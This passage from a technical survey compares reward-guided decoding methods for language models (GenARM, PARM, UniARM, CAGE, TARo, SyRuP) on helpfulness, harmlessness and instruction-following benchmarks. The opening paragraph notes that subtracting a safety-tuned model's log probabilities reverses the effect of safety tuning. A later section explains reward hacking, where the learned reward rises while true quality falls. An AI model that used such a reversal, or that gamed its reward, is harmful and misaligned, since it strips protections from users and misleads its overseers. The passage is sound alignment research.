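Shi and colleagues also tried negative weights, using one model tuned for better answers and one for safer answers. With a weight of 1 on the first model and 0 on the second, the harmlessness score was −8.3. It fell to −12.0 with weights of 2 and −1, and to −14.9 with weights of 5 and −4. Subtracting the safer model's log probabilities lowered the score without anyone training a harmful model, so anyone who can run both models can also reverse the effect of safety tuning.

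### Comparing GenARM with multi-objective decoding

Xu and colleagues did not include MOD in their experiment. *PARM* (2025) compares GenARM, MOD and rewarded soups on PKU-SafeRLHF. It sets β_r to 0.01 for both of GenARM's reward models and uses exponents that sum to one. Two existing reward models scored the responses at 11 weight settings, in steps of 0.1.

The comparison uses two measures. *Hypervolume* is the size of the region covered by a method's trade-offs, so it is larger when results are both good and varied. The *mean inner product* multiplies each quality's score by its requested weight, adds the products, and averages the total over all settings. Suppose a method produces scores of (3, 0) when the user asks only for quality 1 and (0, 3) when the user asks only for quality 2. Its mean inner product is 3. If it swaps the two results, the mean inner product falls to 0, but the hypervolume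 stays the same.

| Method | Base model | Hypervolume | Mean inner product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded soups | Alpaca-7B | 69.8 | 1.40 |
| MOD | Alpaca-7B | 90.0 | 2.15 |
| GenARM | Alpaca-7B | 99.3 | 0.80 |
| MOD, weak-to-strong | Alpaca-65B | 96.6 | 2.94 |
| GenARM | Alpaca-65B | 114.8 | 1.81 |

The weak-to-strong version of MOD uses 7B DPO models to guide the frozen 65B model. At both sizes, GenARM covered a larger region but matched the requested weights less well. Its results on the 7B model also clustered and left gaps, so some trade-offs were hard to obtain by changing the weights in equal steps.

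*PARM* attributes the clustering to the separate training of the two reward models, which can lead to conflicts when the sampler adds their rewards. This is plausible because separately trained scores contain no information about whether the two objectives can be satisfied together. But MOD's models were also trained separately, and they followed the weights better. Karmakar and colleagues' analysis also predicts clustering when one reward varies more than the other, which can happen even when both models use the same β_r. Rescaling GenARM's rewards before combining them would help distinguish these explanations.

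### Rewards that conflict

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment*, object to fixed weighted sums because adding the rewards first may hide conflicts between them. Their method, CAGE, treats each objective as a player in a game. For each candidate token, player j offers an incentive between zero and its full weighted reward w_j q_j. The language model responds with the usual rule, with the total incentive in place of the reward and τ in place of β. Each player gains when the model favours tokens that score highly on that player's own reward, but the incentives it offers are subtracted from that gain. An algorithm adjusts each player's offers in turn, looking for a point where no player can gain by changing only its own.

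The equilibrium is less of a departure from weighted sums than this description suggests. Chen and colleagues prove that, for J objectives, it maximises

Σ_j w_j E_π[q_j] − Jτ · KL(π ‖ π_base) − Jτ · max_v log(π_base(v)/π(v))

The first term is still a fixed weighted sum of the rewards. The second is a KL penalty that grows with the number of objectives. The last term is new and penalises the largest factor by which the model suppresses any candidate.

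This term heavily penalises vetoing a token. Suppose two objectives steer the model at τ = 1, and the sampler cuts a token's probability from 10% to 0.1%, raising the others in proportion. The KL penalty is only about 0.2, but the extra penalty is 9.2. CAGE can therefore preserve tokens that one reward model would wrongly remove. This could also be a disadvantage for harmlessness, since it may be right to veto a dangerous token. Chen and colleagues report better trade-offs than with existing decoding methods, but the algorithm must solve a series of optimisation problems at each decoding step, whereas GenARM only multiplies probabilities.

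*Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (Shen, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes MAHALO, a method that trains one language model for several objectives together. The model has several output layers, each trained with DPO for a different objective, and the sampler adds their logits with adjustable weights. This gives the same product of powers as in MOD, but most of the computation happens only once because the layers share the rest of the network. Unlike GenARM, MAHALO fine-tunes the language model itself.

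In tests on mathematics, human values and tutoring, changing the weights moved MAHALO's output towards the chosen objective and had little effect on the others. The researchers also used a separate model to score candidate steps during generation. This search helped most when a computer could check the answers, as in mathematics. For subjective qualities, where the rewards are noisier, training on several objectives helped more than the search did.

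Another difficulty is that GenARM needs a separate reward model for each preference. *MATO* (2026) argues that training these models becomes resource-intensive as users' preferences change and new objectives appear. GenARM also has to run all of them at every token, so with three objectives it runs three reward models alongside the base model. *PARM* and *UniARM* avoid this by training one reward model that takes the preference weights as input.

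## PARM and UniARM: one reward model that takes the weights as input

GenARM's approach to several qualities has two faults, according to *PARM*, which appeared at the ICML conference in 2025: its cost grows with the number of reward models, and separately trained rewards can conflict, so the output may miss the balance the user asked for. PARM, short for Preference-aware Autoregressive Reward Model, is instead a single reward model whose parameters depend on the requested weights. The weights α = (α₁, …, α_k) are zero or positive and sum to one. The sampler draws each token from

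π(v|s) ∝ π_base(v|s) · π_α(v|s)^(1/β)

This is GenARM's rule for one reward model. The weights determine which reward model π_α the sampler uses.

### An adapter that depends on the weights

Training a separate reward model for every possible set of weights would be infeasible, so PARM changes only a small part of the network. It builds on *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), the method that Xu and colleagues used to train GenARM's reward models. LoRA freezes a weight matrix θ₀ with m rows and n columns, and adds the product of two narrow matrices:

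θ = θ₀ + s · B A

B has size m × r, A has size r × n, and s is a fixed scaling factor. Only B and A change during training. With r = 8 and a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, the usual size in a 7B Llama model, B and A together contain 65,536 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in θ₀.

PARM puts a small r × r matrix between B and A, and the preference weights enter there:

θ(α) = θ₀ + s · B W(α) A

It then splits the added term into a part that is the same for all weights and a part that varies:

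B W(α) A = B₁ W₁ A₁ + B₂ W₂(α) A₂

| Matrix | Size in the experiments | Changes with the weights |
|---|---|---|
| B₁ and B₂ | m × 4 | No |
| A₁ and A₂ | 4 × n | No |
| W₁ | 4 × 4 | No |
| W₂(α) | 4 × 4 | Yes |

A linear layer computes W₂ from the weights, so W₂(α) = α₁M₁ + … + α_kM_k, where M_i is a 4 × 4 matrix learned for quality i. Each quality has only 16 parameters of its own in each adapted matrix. PARM adapts the query, key and value matrices of the attention layers.

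Because the weights sum to one, the reward model's parameters at (0.5, 0.5) are the average of its parameters at (1, 0) and (0, 1). Rewarded soups also averages parameters, but it trains only the models at (1, 0) and (0, 1), while PARM also trains the averaged models.

The paper proves that, for fixed B and A, the products BWA span r² dimensions, and contrasts this with r for ordinary LoRA. The extra dimensions help only when many sets of weights share the same B and A, because for any single set, ordinary LoRA could learn the m × r matrix BW(α) as its B. With a full 4 × 4 W, changing the weights can connect any of four input features to any of four output features, whereas with a diagonal W it could only rescale four fixed connections.

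### Training on randomly chosen weights

Each training step of PARM works as follows:

1. Draw a random weight vector α.
2. Compute the reward model's parameters θ(α).
3. For each quality i, take a batch of preference pairs labelled for that quality and compute GenARM's preference loss, ℓ_i.
4. Add the losses to get α₁ℓ₁ + … + α_kℓ_k, and update the adapter to reduce this total.

Chen and colleagues retrained PARM as a baseline for their game-based method, CAGE, and drew the weights from a Dirichlet distribution with parameter 0.5. For two qualities, 41% of the draws put one weight within 0.1 of 0 and the other within 0.1 of 1, while only 13% put both between 0.4 and 0.6, so the model trains on lopsided weights much more often than balanced ones.

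The total loss leads to a different target from GenARM's weighted sum of rewards. Suppose annotators prefer response A to response B with probability P_i when they judge quality i. With unlimited data, and if a single reward can fit all the pairs at once, the loss is lowest when

predicted preference for A = α₁P₁ + … + α_kP_k

PARM therefore averages probabilities, whereas a weighted sum of rewards averages log odds. Suppose 99% of annotators find A less harmful but only 30% find it more helpful. With equal weights, PARM's target is a 64.5% preference for A, while the weighted sum gives 86.7%. Even if every annotator found A less harmful, PARM's target would rise only to 65%. With a weighted sum, a nearly unanimous preference on one quality can outweigh any opposing preference on another that isn't itself unanimous.

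This may partly explain why PARM follows the requested weights better in its own tests. In a weighted sum of rewards, a quality's influence depends on both the user's weight for it and how strongly annotators agree about it. In PARM's loss, the weights act more like shares of a vote. The disadvantage is that the loss doesn't account for how strongly people feel, so a slight gain in helpfulness can count for as much as avoiding a serious harm.

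Separately trained rewards also can't show whether a response can still satisfy both qualities at once. PARM's token-level rewards can, because one set of parameters learns from the labels for both. However, the sampler still omits the base model's lookahead term.

### PARM's tests against GenARM

PARM reports experiments on two tasks. The safety task is the PKU-SafeRLHF comparison of helpfulness and harmlessness described earlier, with 8,000 training pairs and 1,500 test prompts. The assistant task adds humour and uses 10,000 dialogues from HH-RLHF for training, 1,000 for testing, and 36 weight settings. Existing reward models scored the responses in both tasks.

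| Base model | Reward model | Qualities | Hypervolume: GenARM, PARM | Mean inner product: GenARM, PARM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | 7B | 2 | 99.3, 113.4 | 0.80, 2.59 |
| Alpaca-65B | 7B | 2 | 114.8, 121.7 | 1.81, 3.46 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 1.1B | 3 | 44.4, 82.1 | 0.93, 1.42 |

PARM did better on both measures in every test, including the two in which a small reward model guided a larger base model. On the safety task, PARM's results also covered the range of trade-offs more evenly than GenARM's.

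The percentage improvements that the paper reports, such as 14.1% in hypervolume and 223.8% in mean inner product, are not very informative. Hypervolume depends on the choice of a reference point, which marks the lower corner of the region it measures. If a method scores (3, 1) and (1, 3), the rectangles from a reference point of (0, 0) to these scores cover an area of 5. A third result at (2, 2) raises the area to 6, an improvement of 20%. With the reference point at (−10, −10), the same result raises the area from 165 to 166, or 0.6%. The mean inner product has a similar problem, because adding 5 to every score adds 5 to the measure.

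The mean inner product may also depend more on harmlessness than on helpfulness, because harmlessness scores can span a wider range. For two example prompts that *UniARM* prints in full, harmlessness scores run from about −44 to 19 and helpfulness scores from about −6 to 14.

On the safety task, PARM trained for two passes over the data and each GenARM reward model for one, so extra training may explain some of the difference. It can't explain the result on the assistant task, where all the reward models trained for one pass and PARM's lead in hypervolume was larger.

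Another experiment on the safety task compared adapter designs with similar numbers of parameters. SVD-LoRA, an existing diagonal design, reached a hypervolume of 101.8 and a mean inner product of 1.62. PARM's adapter reached 104.4 and 2.38 without its shared part, and 113.4 and 2.59 when complete. Most of the improvement in following the weights therefore came with the full matrix, and most of the improvement in hypervolume came with the shared part.

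### What one reward model saves

With k qualities, GenARM runs the base model and k reward models at every token, while PARM runs the base model and one reward model. The paper describes this as k times faster inference, but that applies only to the reward models, because the base model takes as long as before. On the assistant task, generating 512 tokens took 48.4 seconds with GenARM and 39.0 with PARM, about a fifth less. Removing two reward models saved little time because they had only 1.1B parameters each, compared with 7B for the base model.

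The saving grows with the size of the reward models. In the UniARM paper's test with 7B reward models, a 13B base model and three qualities, generating 128 tokens took 8.7 seconds with PARM and 18.6 with GenARM. PARM also had a third as many trainable parameters (6.3 million instead of 18.9 million), since the 16 extra numbers per quality are negligible next to B and A.

### UniARM: scaling and shifting shared features

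UniARM, released in February 2026, keeps PARM's single reward model and sampling rule but changes the adapter. It argues that when PARM divides the adapter into shared and preference-specific parts, the shared part can fail to learn everything the qualities have in common, and the preference-specific part can fail to isolate what is particular to each quality. UniARM calls the result *feature entanglement*, in which features of different qualities mix, so a change in the weights affects the output in unintended ways.

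In UniARM, only the shared part reads the text. If h is the input to a layer, the shared features are

h′ = (θ₀ + B₁ W₁ A₁) h

The preference weights then scale and shift each feature:

output = (1 + γ) ⊙ h′ + η

Here ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and γ and η are vectors with m entries. If h′ is (2, 4), γ is (0.5, −0.25) and η is (0, 1), the output is (3, 4). Both γ and η depend on the requested weights but not on the text, so the same scaling and shift apply at every token.

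To compute them, UniARM starts from a written description of each quality, such as "The response should be cheerful and amusing." The reward model's embedding layer converts each description to a vector o_i, and the preference weights combine these into o′ = α₁o₁ + … + α_ko_k. The scaling and shift are then

γ = B₂ W_γ A₂ o′ and η = B₂ W_η A₂ o′

B₂ and A₂ have the same sizes as in PARM, while W_γ and W_η are 4 × 4 matrices shared across all the qualities. The number of trainable parameters therefore does not grow with k. This saves almost no parameters in practice, because PARM's adapter is the same size with two qualities and has only 16 more parameters per adapted matrix with three.

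More importantly, the weights in PARM alter a small correction of rank at most 4, while those in UniARM rescale the outputs of the whole matrix, including the pre-trained part. However, they can't change how a UniARM layer combines its inputs within any one feature. Both designs still average parameters. Since γ and η are linear in the weights, each adapted layer of UniARM at (0.5, 0.5) is also the exact average of its versions at (1, 0) and (0, 1).

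UniARM's training adds a loss to PARM's. Reward models score both responses in a pair on every quality, and the scores are combined using the sampled weights to give one overall label. Suppose response A scores 10 points higher than response B on harmlessness, which has a weight of 0.3, and 1 point lower on helpfulness, which has a weight of 0.7. The separate losses for each quality favour B overall because helpfulness has the larger weight, but the weighted scores favour A by 3.0 − 0.7 = 2.3 points. Unlike PARM's loss, the added loss accounts for the size of the differences, but it requires numerical scores as well as preference labels.

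### UniARM's tests

UniARM repeats the safety task with a limit of 512 tokens per response instead of 1,024. It uses larger models from the Tulu 2 family for the assistant task.

| Base model | Reward model | Measure | GenARM | PARM | UniARM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | 7B | Hypervolume | 97.7 | 109.0 | 129.2 |
| Alpaca-7B | 7B | Mean inner product | 1.78 | 2.75 | 3.58 |
| Alpaca-65B | 7B | Hypervolume | 111.7 | 120.9 | 131.8 |
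| Alpaca-65B | 7B | Mean inner product | 1.99 | 3.52 | 3.76 |
| Tulu 2 13B | 7B | Hypervolume | 97.4 | 119.2 | 125.6 |
| Tulu 2 13B | 7B | Mean inner product | 1.07 | 1.21 | 1.34 |

UniARM had the best results in every experiment, and it ran as fast as PARM with almost the same number of parameters. Its lead was largest on Alpaca-7B, where the new adapter accounted for about 70% of the improvement over PARM in hypervolume and about 60% in mean inner product. The added loss accounted for the rest. A version that used all its parameters for scaling and shifting, with no shared adapter, did worse than PARM on both measures.

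These results support the new adapter but do not test the explanation for it, because nobody measured how entangled the features were. The researchers cite example responses in which PARM reacts erratically to the weights. On a prompt about vandalising a classroom, PARM's helpfulness score rose from 3.75 to 11.1 when the weight on helpfulness fell from 0.6 to 0.5. But UniARM's score on the same prompt also moved the wrong way, from −1.79 to 1.56, when the weight fell from 0.3 to 0.2.

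The measure may also favour UniARM, because the reward models that label its training data appear to be the same ones that score the test responses. Training towards a scorer tends to raise the score whether or not people would prefer the responses. A human evaluation, or scores from an unrelated reward model, would show how much of UniARM's lead this explains.

GenARM's mean inner product on Alpaca-7B was 0.80 in PARM's experiment and 1.78 in UniARM's, although both experiments used the same settings to train GenARM's reward models. That difference is larger than UniARM's lead of 0.83 over PARM. Neither paper reports uncertainties for these scores, so the smaller differences in the table could easily be noise.

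### Reruns that favour separate reward models

PARM's advantage over GenARM disappeared when Chen and colleagues reran both methods from the official code in 2026. On Alpaca-7B, GenARM had a hypervolume of 110.7 and PARM 102.6, with almost identical mean inner products (0.506 and 0.502). On Alpaca-65B, GenARM scored higher on both hypervolume (262.2 vs. 222.0) and mean inner product (0.722 vs. 0.657).

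Both methods were baselines for CAGE, so Chen and colleagues had no obvious reason to favour one over the other. They used 1,000 test prompts and plotted trade-offs for helpfulness weights from 0.1 to 0.8, which leaves out the most extreme ones. GenARM's adapters had rank 4 instead of the 8 in PARM's experiment, which should have hurt GenARM if it had any effect. It is unclear which change reversed the order. Two comparisons now favour PARM and one favours GenARM, so the evidence that joint training gives better trade-offs is weaker than either original paper suggests. The saving in computation doesn't depend on these scores.

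Chen and colleagues also applied CAGE to PARM's trained reward model. They queried it at (1, 0) and (0, 1) and combined the two sets of rewards afterwards, instead of querying it at the mixed weights. Hypervolume rose from 102.6 to 176.6. The gain may come from mixing the rewards outside the adapter, but the two methods also steered with different strengths. CAGE divides its rewards by τ = 0.1, whereas PARM's experiments use β = 1. A comparison at equal KL divergence from the base model would show whether the mixing itself caused the improvement.

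*MAVIS* instead trains a separate 1.1B value model for each quality to predict the final reward, retrains the models on text generated with their own guidance, and sums their predictions using the user's weights. On 100 PKU-SafeRLHF prompts, it achieved better trade-offs than most of those PARM reached with a 7B reward model. At equal weights, however, MAVIS's responses won only 52% of comparisons judged by Qwen 2.5 72B, which is indistinguishable from a tie. MAVIS's training is also more complex because each round requires generating new responses.

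### Adding a reward, or leaving the trained range

With GenARM, a developer who wants to add brevity to helpfulness and harmlessness trains one new reward model and leaves the others unchanged. PARM's adapter has no input for brevity, so the developer must collect preference pairs for it and retrain the shared model on all three qualities, a limitation that *MAVIS* also points out. Retraining can change how the model balances helpfulness and harmlessness, so the developer has to test those again.

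It might take less training to freeze B and A and learn only a new 4 × 4 matrix M₃ for each layer. This would work only if the directions learned for helpfulness and harmlessness were also useful for brevity. Another option is to train a separate reward model for brevity and multiply its probabilities with PARM's, since both have GenARM's form. That would bring back the extra computation and possible conflicts of a separate model, but only for the new quality. The PARM and UniARM experiments did not test either option.

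UniARM would need preference data and further training to handle a new quality. Its input is a written description, so one could give it the embedding of "The response should be brief" without changing the architecture. But its reward models were trained on only two or three descriptions, which is too few to learn how descriptions relate to preferences in general, and the tests cover only qualities from training.

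The tests also stay within the range of weights used in training, where each weight is between zero and one and the weights sum to one. Positive weights outside this range can be rescaled to fit it. A user who wants weights of 2 and 6 can ask for (0.25, 0.75) and divide β by 8, which keeps the ratio and increases the strength of the steering. Negative weights can't be rescaled to fit the range. At (1.5, −0.5), PARM would use W₂ = 1.5M₁ − 0.5M₂, a combination that its training never included.

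Of these experiments, only the *MAVIS* comparison uses weights outside the range PARM was trained on. *MAVIS* doubled both weights, so that they summed to two, to strengthen PARM's influence. If those weights go into the adapter, they double W₂ but leave W₁ and the exponent 1/β unchanged, which is not the same as doubling the strength of the steering. The purpose was to compare PARM with MAVIS, so the experiment doesn't establish whether PARM still follows a requested balance when the weights are outside its training range.

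## TARo and SyRuP: controlling how strongly the reward changes each token

PARM's weights change what the reward model favours, but β stays the same at every token of every response. If β is too large, the reward hardly changes the output. If it is too small, either the sampler exploits mistakes in the reward model or the text degrades, as when ARGS produced gibberish. *TARo*, released in March 2026, tested GenARM at many strengths and found that the best strength differed substantially between tasks and between model families. Its method trains a small network to set the strength at each token. SyRuP, from July 2026, keeps the strength fixed but applies the reward only to tokens that are already plausible under the base model.

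### Reward over-optimisation

*Reward over-optimisation*, or *reward hacking*, means raising the learned reward while lowering the quality it should measure. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) traces it to Goodhart's law, by which an imperfect measure becomes unreliable when strongly optimised.

In the three-response example from the background section, the base model gives A, B and C probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%, and their rewards are 0, 1 and 2. Suppose C's reward is wrong and its true value is −1. The table shows the averages at the response-level optimum.

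| β | Probability of C | Learned reward | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1% | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 6.1% | 0.32 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 25.9% | 0.83 | 0.06 |
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | 2.00 | −1.00 |

Mild steering helps because it mostly favours B. Stronger steering favours C, so the true value falls while the learned reward keeps rising. A more exact sampler wouldn't help, because these distributions are already the exact optima. If the reward model overrates a response by ε, the response's odds at the optimum are too high by a factor of exp(ε/β). *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) likewise finds that the impact of an imperfect reward grows exponentially as the KL penalty shrinks.

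In over-optimisation, the learned reward rises while the text gets worse, so detecting it requires a separate measure of quality. This differs from the failures of ARGS and PARGS at high weights, where the learned reward itself fell. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, found over-optimisation when they steered Qwen3-8B with ARGS. The reward rose, but the share of comparisons that GPT-4 judged a win or a tie dropped below 40%. *Entropy Aware Reward Guidance for Diffusion Language Model Alignment* (2026) reports a similar pattern in diffusion language models, which revise many tokens in parallel. More guidance steps raised the reward but eventually led to reward hacking, and the best number of steps varied by dataset.

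### Choosing a strength for each prompt or task

One remedy is to keep the reward between 0 and B. The optimal policy then makes no response more than exp(B/β) times as likely as the base model does, so the KL divergence is at most B/β. Wang and colleagues prove that, within these limits, the reward that serves the user best is B for every response above a quality threshold and 0 for every response below it. They estimate the threshold for each prompt from a sample of the base model's responses.

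In the paper's example, the base model gives a politically slanted answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time. The user values these answers at 1 and 2, respectively. With those values as rewards and β = 1, the optimal policy gives the neutral answer only 23% of the time. Changing the rewards to 0 and 3 raises that to 69%. In practice, the threshold comes from the learned reward, so the method limits the damage from a wrong ranking but can't correct the ranking itself.

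Another option is to choose the strength using a small set of prompts with known answers. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, sample several responses to each prompt and adjust the exponents on the base model and the reward model to make correct responses more likely. They also derive the best weights for a simplified case with two possible answers, where each model's log odds for the right answer follow a normal distribution. If the models' errors are independent, each model's weight should be proportional to its average log odds divided by their variance. A reward model with the same average log odds as the base model but four times the variance should get a quarter of the base model's weight.

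This kind of calibration gives one set of weights for a whole task, so it can't adjust when the reward model is reliable at some tokens and unreliable at others.

### TARo's reward model and router

TARo trains its reward model with GenARM's preference loss on pairs of correct and incorrect steps in mathematical solutions. Both steps in a pair follow the same problem and the same correct beginning, so the loss only has to distribute credit among the tokens of one step.

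The *router* is a network with one hidden layer of 128 units. At each token it reads the logits of both models and outputs a number α_t between 0 and 1, which the sampler uses to average the logits:

z(v) = (1 − α_t) · z_base(v) + α_t · z_r(v)

At α_t = 0 the base model alone determines the token, and at α_t = 1 the reward model alone does. With Llama 3.1, the router takes all 128,256 logits from each model as input and has 33 million parameters. With Qwen 2.5, it takes only the 1,000 largest logits from each model and a learned vector identifying each token. A router that used the base model's internal states would need retraining for a larger model, but logits have the same format at every size.

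Both language models stay frozen while the router trains on 2,000 example responses, half of them mathematical and half from UltraFeedback. The loss is the negative log probability that the combined model gives to each token y* of the example. Writing d(v) for z_r(v) − z_base(v), the gradient of that log probability with respect to α_t is

d(y*) − Σ_v π(v|s) d(v)

Training therefore raises α_t where switching to the reward model would raise the correct token's score more than the average candidate's. For Qwen, the loss also penalizes values of α_t near 0.5, which pushes the router to rely mostly on one model.

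Training the router does not require labels for the right weights. But the loss measures only how well the combined model predicts the examples, so the router is not trained to reach the response-level optimum for any particular β. The user also no longer has a β to adjust.

### Mixture or product

The paper gives two incompatible versions of its sampling rule. The router's description averages logits, as above, but the formula for the final decoding step averages probabilities:

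(1 − α_t) · π_base(v|s) + α_t · π_r(v|s)

This is a *mixture*. Averaging logits instead gives a *product*:

π(v|s) ∝ π_base(v|s)^(1−α_t) · π_r(v|s)^(α_t)

The difference matters most where the models disagree. Here is an example with three candidate tokens and α_t = 0.5.

| Distribution | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50% | 49% | 1% |
| Reward model | 50% | 1% | 49% |
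| Mixture | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Product | 78% | 11% | 11% |

Half of the tokens sampled from the mixture are very unlikely under one of the models, whereas sampling from the product mostly gives the token that is reasonably likely under both.

TARo almost certainly uses the product in its experiments. The router's equation and diagram both combine logits, and TARo calls its method "token-level logit routing" in the conclusion. TARo writes GenARM's formula as the sum π_base + απ_r, which isn't a probability distribution because its values add up to 1 + α.

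The product is also a case of the next-token rule, with log(π_r/π_base) as the token-level reward and β = 1/α_t. The base model's exponent shrinks as α_t grows in TARo, whereas in GenARM it stays at 1 however strong the reward is. TARo's router can therefore have a token chosen by the reward model alone.

### What the router improved

The table adds TARo to the earlier test of GenARM, which used the same reward models at a fixed weight of 0.5. MedXpertQA tests clinical reasoning. The AlpacaEval column gives the length-controlled win rate, and all scores are percentages.

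| Base model | Method | MATH500 | MedXpertQA | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Unsteered | 32.0 | 13.0 | 17.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GenARM | 49.2 | 11.2 | 10.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | TARo | 54.4 | 13.2 | 20.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | Unsteered | 60.8 | 11.8 | 33.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | GenARM | 56.4 | 9.8 | 18.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | TARo | 64.8 | 9.8 | 21.6 |

TARo matched or beat GenARM on every test, and with Llama it kept the gain in mathematics without GenARM's loss on general instructions. But with Qwen, it scored 12 points lower on AlpacaEval than the base model did without steering. A perfect router would have set α_t to zero there and matched the base model. The clinical scores are weak evidence, because the sample questions in the paper have ten options, so guessing would score about 10%.

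With 500 problems, each MATH500 score has a standard error of about 2 points, so Qwen's gain of 4 points over the unsteered model could be due to chance. The gain also depended on the router's settings. Only one of the five versions tested with Qwen produced it, and the other four scored between 59.8% and 61.8%, close to the unsteered model.

*TARo* argues that control at each token is essential, because a token-level router scored 49.6% on MATH500 with Llama, while a router that chose one weight per prompt scored only 33.2%. Both routers read the models' internal states. But a constant weight of 0.5 scored 49.2%, almost the same as the token-level router. The prompt-level router could have matched the constant by always choosing 0.5, so its low score shows that it learned poor weights. The token-level router clearly beat the constant only when it took logits as input instead, scoring 54.4%.

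The same reward models and routers also steered Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 14B without retraining. TARo again beat both the unsteered models and GenARM, with substantial gains on MATH500 and smaller ones on MedXpertQA.

The router can be slow when it reads the whole vocabulary. With Llama, TARo generated 32.5 tokens per second, compared with GenARM's 80.7, but completed 14% more queries per second, presumably because its responses were shorter. With Qwen, TARo generated tokens as fast as GenARM but completed 31% fewer queries per second.

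### SyRuP: a reward for following the system prompt

A *system prompt* contains a developer's standing instructions to a model, such as a persona, a format or safety rules. An ordinary reward model reads it as part of one long text, together with the user's message and the response. Kim, Kang and Kim (2026), in *SyRuP*, keep it separate, so that the reward model can consult it directly at every token. Their reward model is a small *cross-attention head* on top of the frozen base model, and it works as follows:

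1. The base model computes a hidden state, a vector of numbers, for each token of the system prompt. The head stores these and reuses them throughout the response.
2. The head compares the hidden states of the user's message and the response so far with the stored ones, and averages the stored states with more weight on the relevant parts of the system prompt.
3. A two-layer network combines this average with the hidden states from the conversation. Its output at the latest position is a vector z_t.
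4. The reward of candidate v is the dot product z_t · e_v, where e_v is the vector that the base model itself uses to compute the token's logit.

The base model's logit is h_t · e_v, where h_t is its latest hidden state. Adding the reward with weight λ_r gives (h_t + λ_r z_t) · e_v, so the reward has the same effect as shifting the base model's last hidden state by λ_r z_t. The head therefore adds little computation, and using it alone made generation take only 1.04 times as long.

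The head trains on about 65,000 preference pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss. In each pair, the preferred response follows the given system prompt, while the rejected one answers the same user but follows a different system prompt, so it is often a good response to that other prompt. A response's reward is the average of its token-level rewards, which avoids the length penalty in GenARM's sum of log probabilities.

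### Plausible tokens and the contrastive signal

SyRuP scores only the ten tokens that the base model ranks highest. Limits like this exist because token-level rewards are least reliable for unlikely tokens. *Alignment-Aware Decoding* (2025) scores tokens by the log ratio of their probabilities under a DPO model and the model before DPO, and reports that maximising this score without a limit typically produces degenerate text. A token that DPO raises from 0.001% to 0.1% scores 4.6, while one that it raises from 30% to 60% scores only 0.7.

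SyRuP also uses a *contrastive signal*, which needs no training. The base model runs a second time with a neutral system prompt, and the signal Δ(v) is the token's logit under the real system prompt minus its logit under the neutral one. The sampler picks the candidate with the highest value of

base logit + λ_r · reward + λ_c · Δ(v)

With the default λ_c = 2 and no reward term, this is equivalent to ranking tokens by π(v | real prompt)³ / π(v | neutral prompt)². Suppose a system prompt asking for a formal tone raises the probability of "Hello" from 10% to 40% and lowers that of "Hey" from 90% to 60%. Greedy decoding would still pick "Hey", but the contrastive signal ranks "Hello" first, with a score of 6.4 against 0.27. SyRuP amplifies the difference between two prompts much as emulated fine-tuning amplifies the difference between two models.

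### How well SyRuP followed instructions

Kim and colleagues' main test, Multifaceted-Bench, pairs 921 prompts with detailed system prompts. GPT-4o mini rated each response from 1 to 5. IFEval contains instructions that a program can check, such as avoiding commas, and its scores are percentages.

| Base model | Multifaceted-Bench: unsteered, GenARM, SyRuP | IFEval: unsteered, GenARM, SyRuP |
|---|---|---|
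| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 3.25, 3.74, 3.95 | 31.5, 41.0, 41.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.81, 4.08, 4.23 | 62.3, 63.1, 65.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.91, 4.18, 4.32 | 65.3, 71.4, 71.2 |
| Qwen3 14B | 4.36, 4.46, 4.52 | not reported |

On the three smaller models, SyRuP beats GenARM on Multifaceted-Bench by more than chance would explain, but their scores on IFEval are indistinguishable. The comparison favours SyRuP, because Kim and colleagues tuned its weights on a fifth of Multifaceted-Bench, while GenARM ran at a weight of 1 with no reported tuning.

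The largest improvement came in conversations where the user's instructions conflicted with the system prompt over several turns. Qwen 2.5 1.5B obeyed the system prompt in 6.5% of these cases without steering, 9.6% with GenARM and 25.0% with SyRuP.

Much of SyRuP's gain on Multifaceted-Bench seems to come from better general quality. The benchmark has several system prompts for each question, each with its own marking criteria, so Kim and colleagues could also mark responses by the criteria for a different system prompt. SyRuP's lead over the unsteered model then shrank from 0.70 to 0.46, so about two thirds of the gain remained, although the two sets of criteria may overlap.

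For Qwen 2.5 1.5B, they also tested each signal separately.

| Signals used | Average score | Time relative to unsteered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.25 | 1.00 |
| Reward only | 3.43 | 1.04 |
| Contrastive only | 3.68 | 2.02 |
| Both | 3.95 | 2.18 |

The contrastive signal helps more than the learned reward, but it doubles the time because the base model has to run twice. Using both signals gives roughly the sum of their separate gains, and their rankings of the candidates are almost uncorrelated, so they seem to carry different information.

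The reward weight has a narrow useful range. With the contrastive signal on, the average score on the held-out prompts was 3.96 at the default λ_r of 0.05, 3.60 at 0.2, 2.15 at 0.5 and 1.42 at 1. The last two scores are far below the unsteered model's 3.25, even though the sampler could choose only among the base model's top ten tokens. A series of plausible tokens can evidently make bad text. Changing the number of candidates from 3 to 100 at the default weights changed the score by less than 0.07. The experiment didn't track the learned reward, so the drop at high λ_r could be due to over-optimisation or to incoherent text.

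### Where in a response guidance matters

TARo's router gives the reward model the most weight on tokens that organise a solution, such as "Step", "cases", "Find" and "determine". It leaves words from the problem, such as "students", "houses" and "profit", to the base model. This fits the idea that a reward model for reasoning matters most where the model chooses the next step. But the router and the reward model were both trained on the same set of worked solutions, so the high weights may partly reflect that dataset's style. The weights also don't show that steering only those tokens would be enough.

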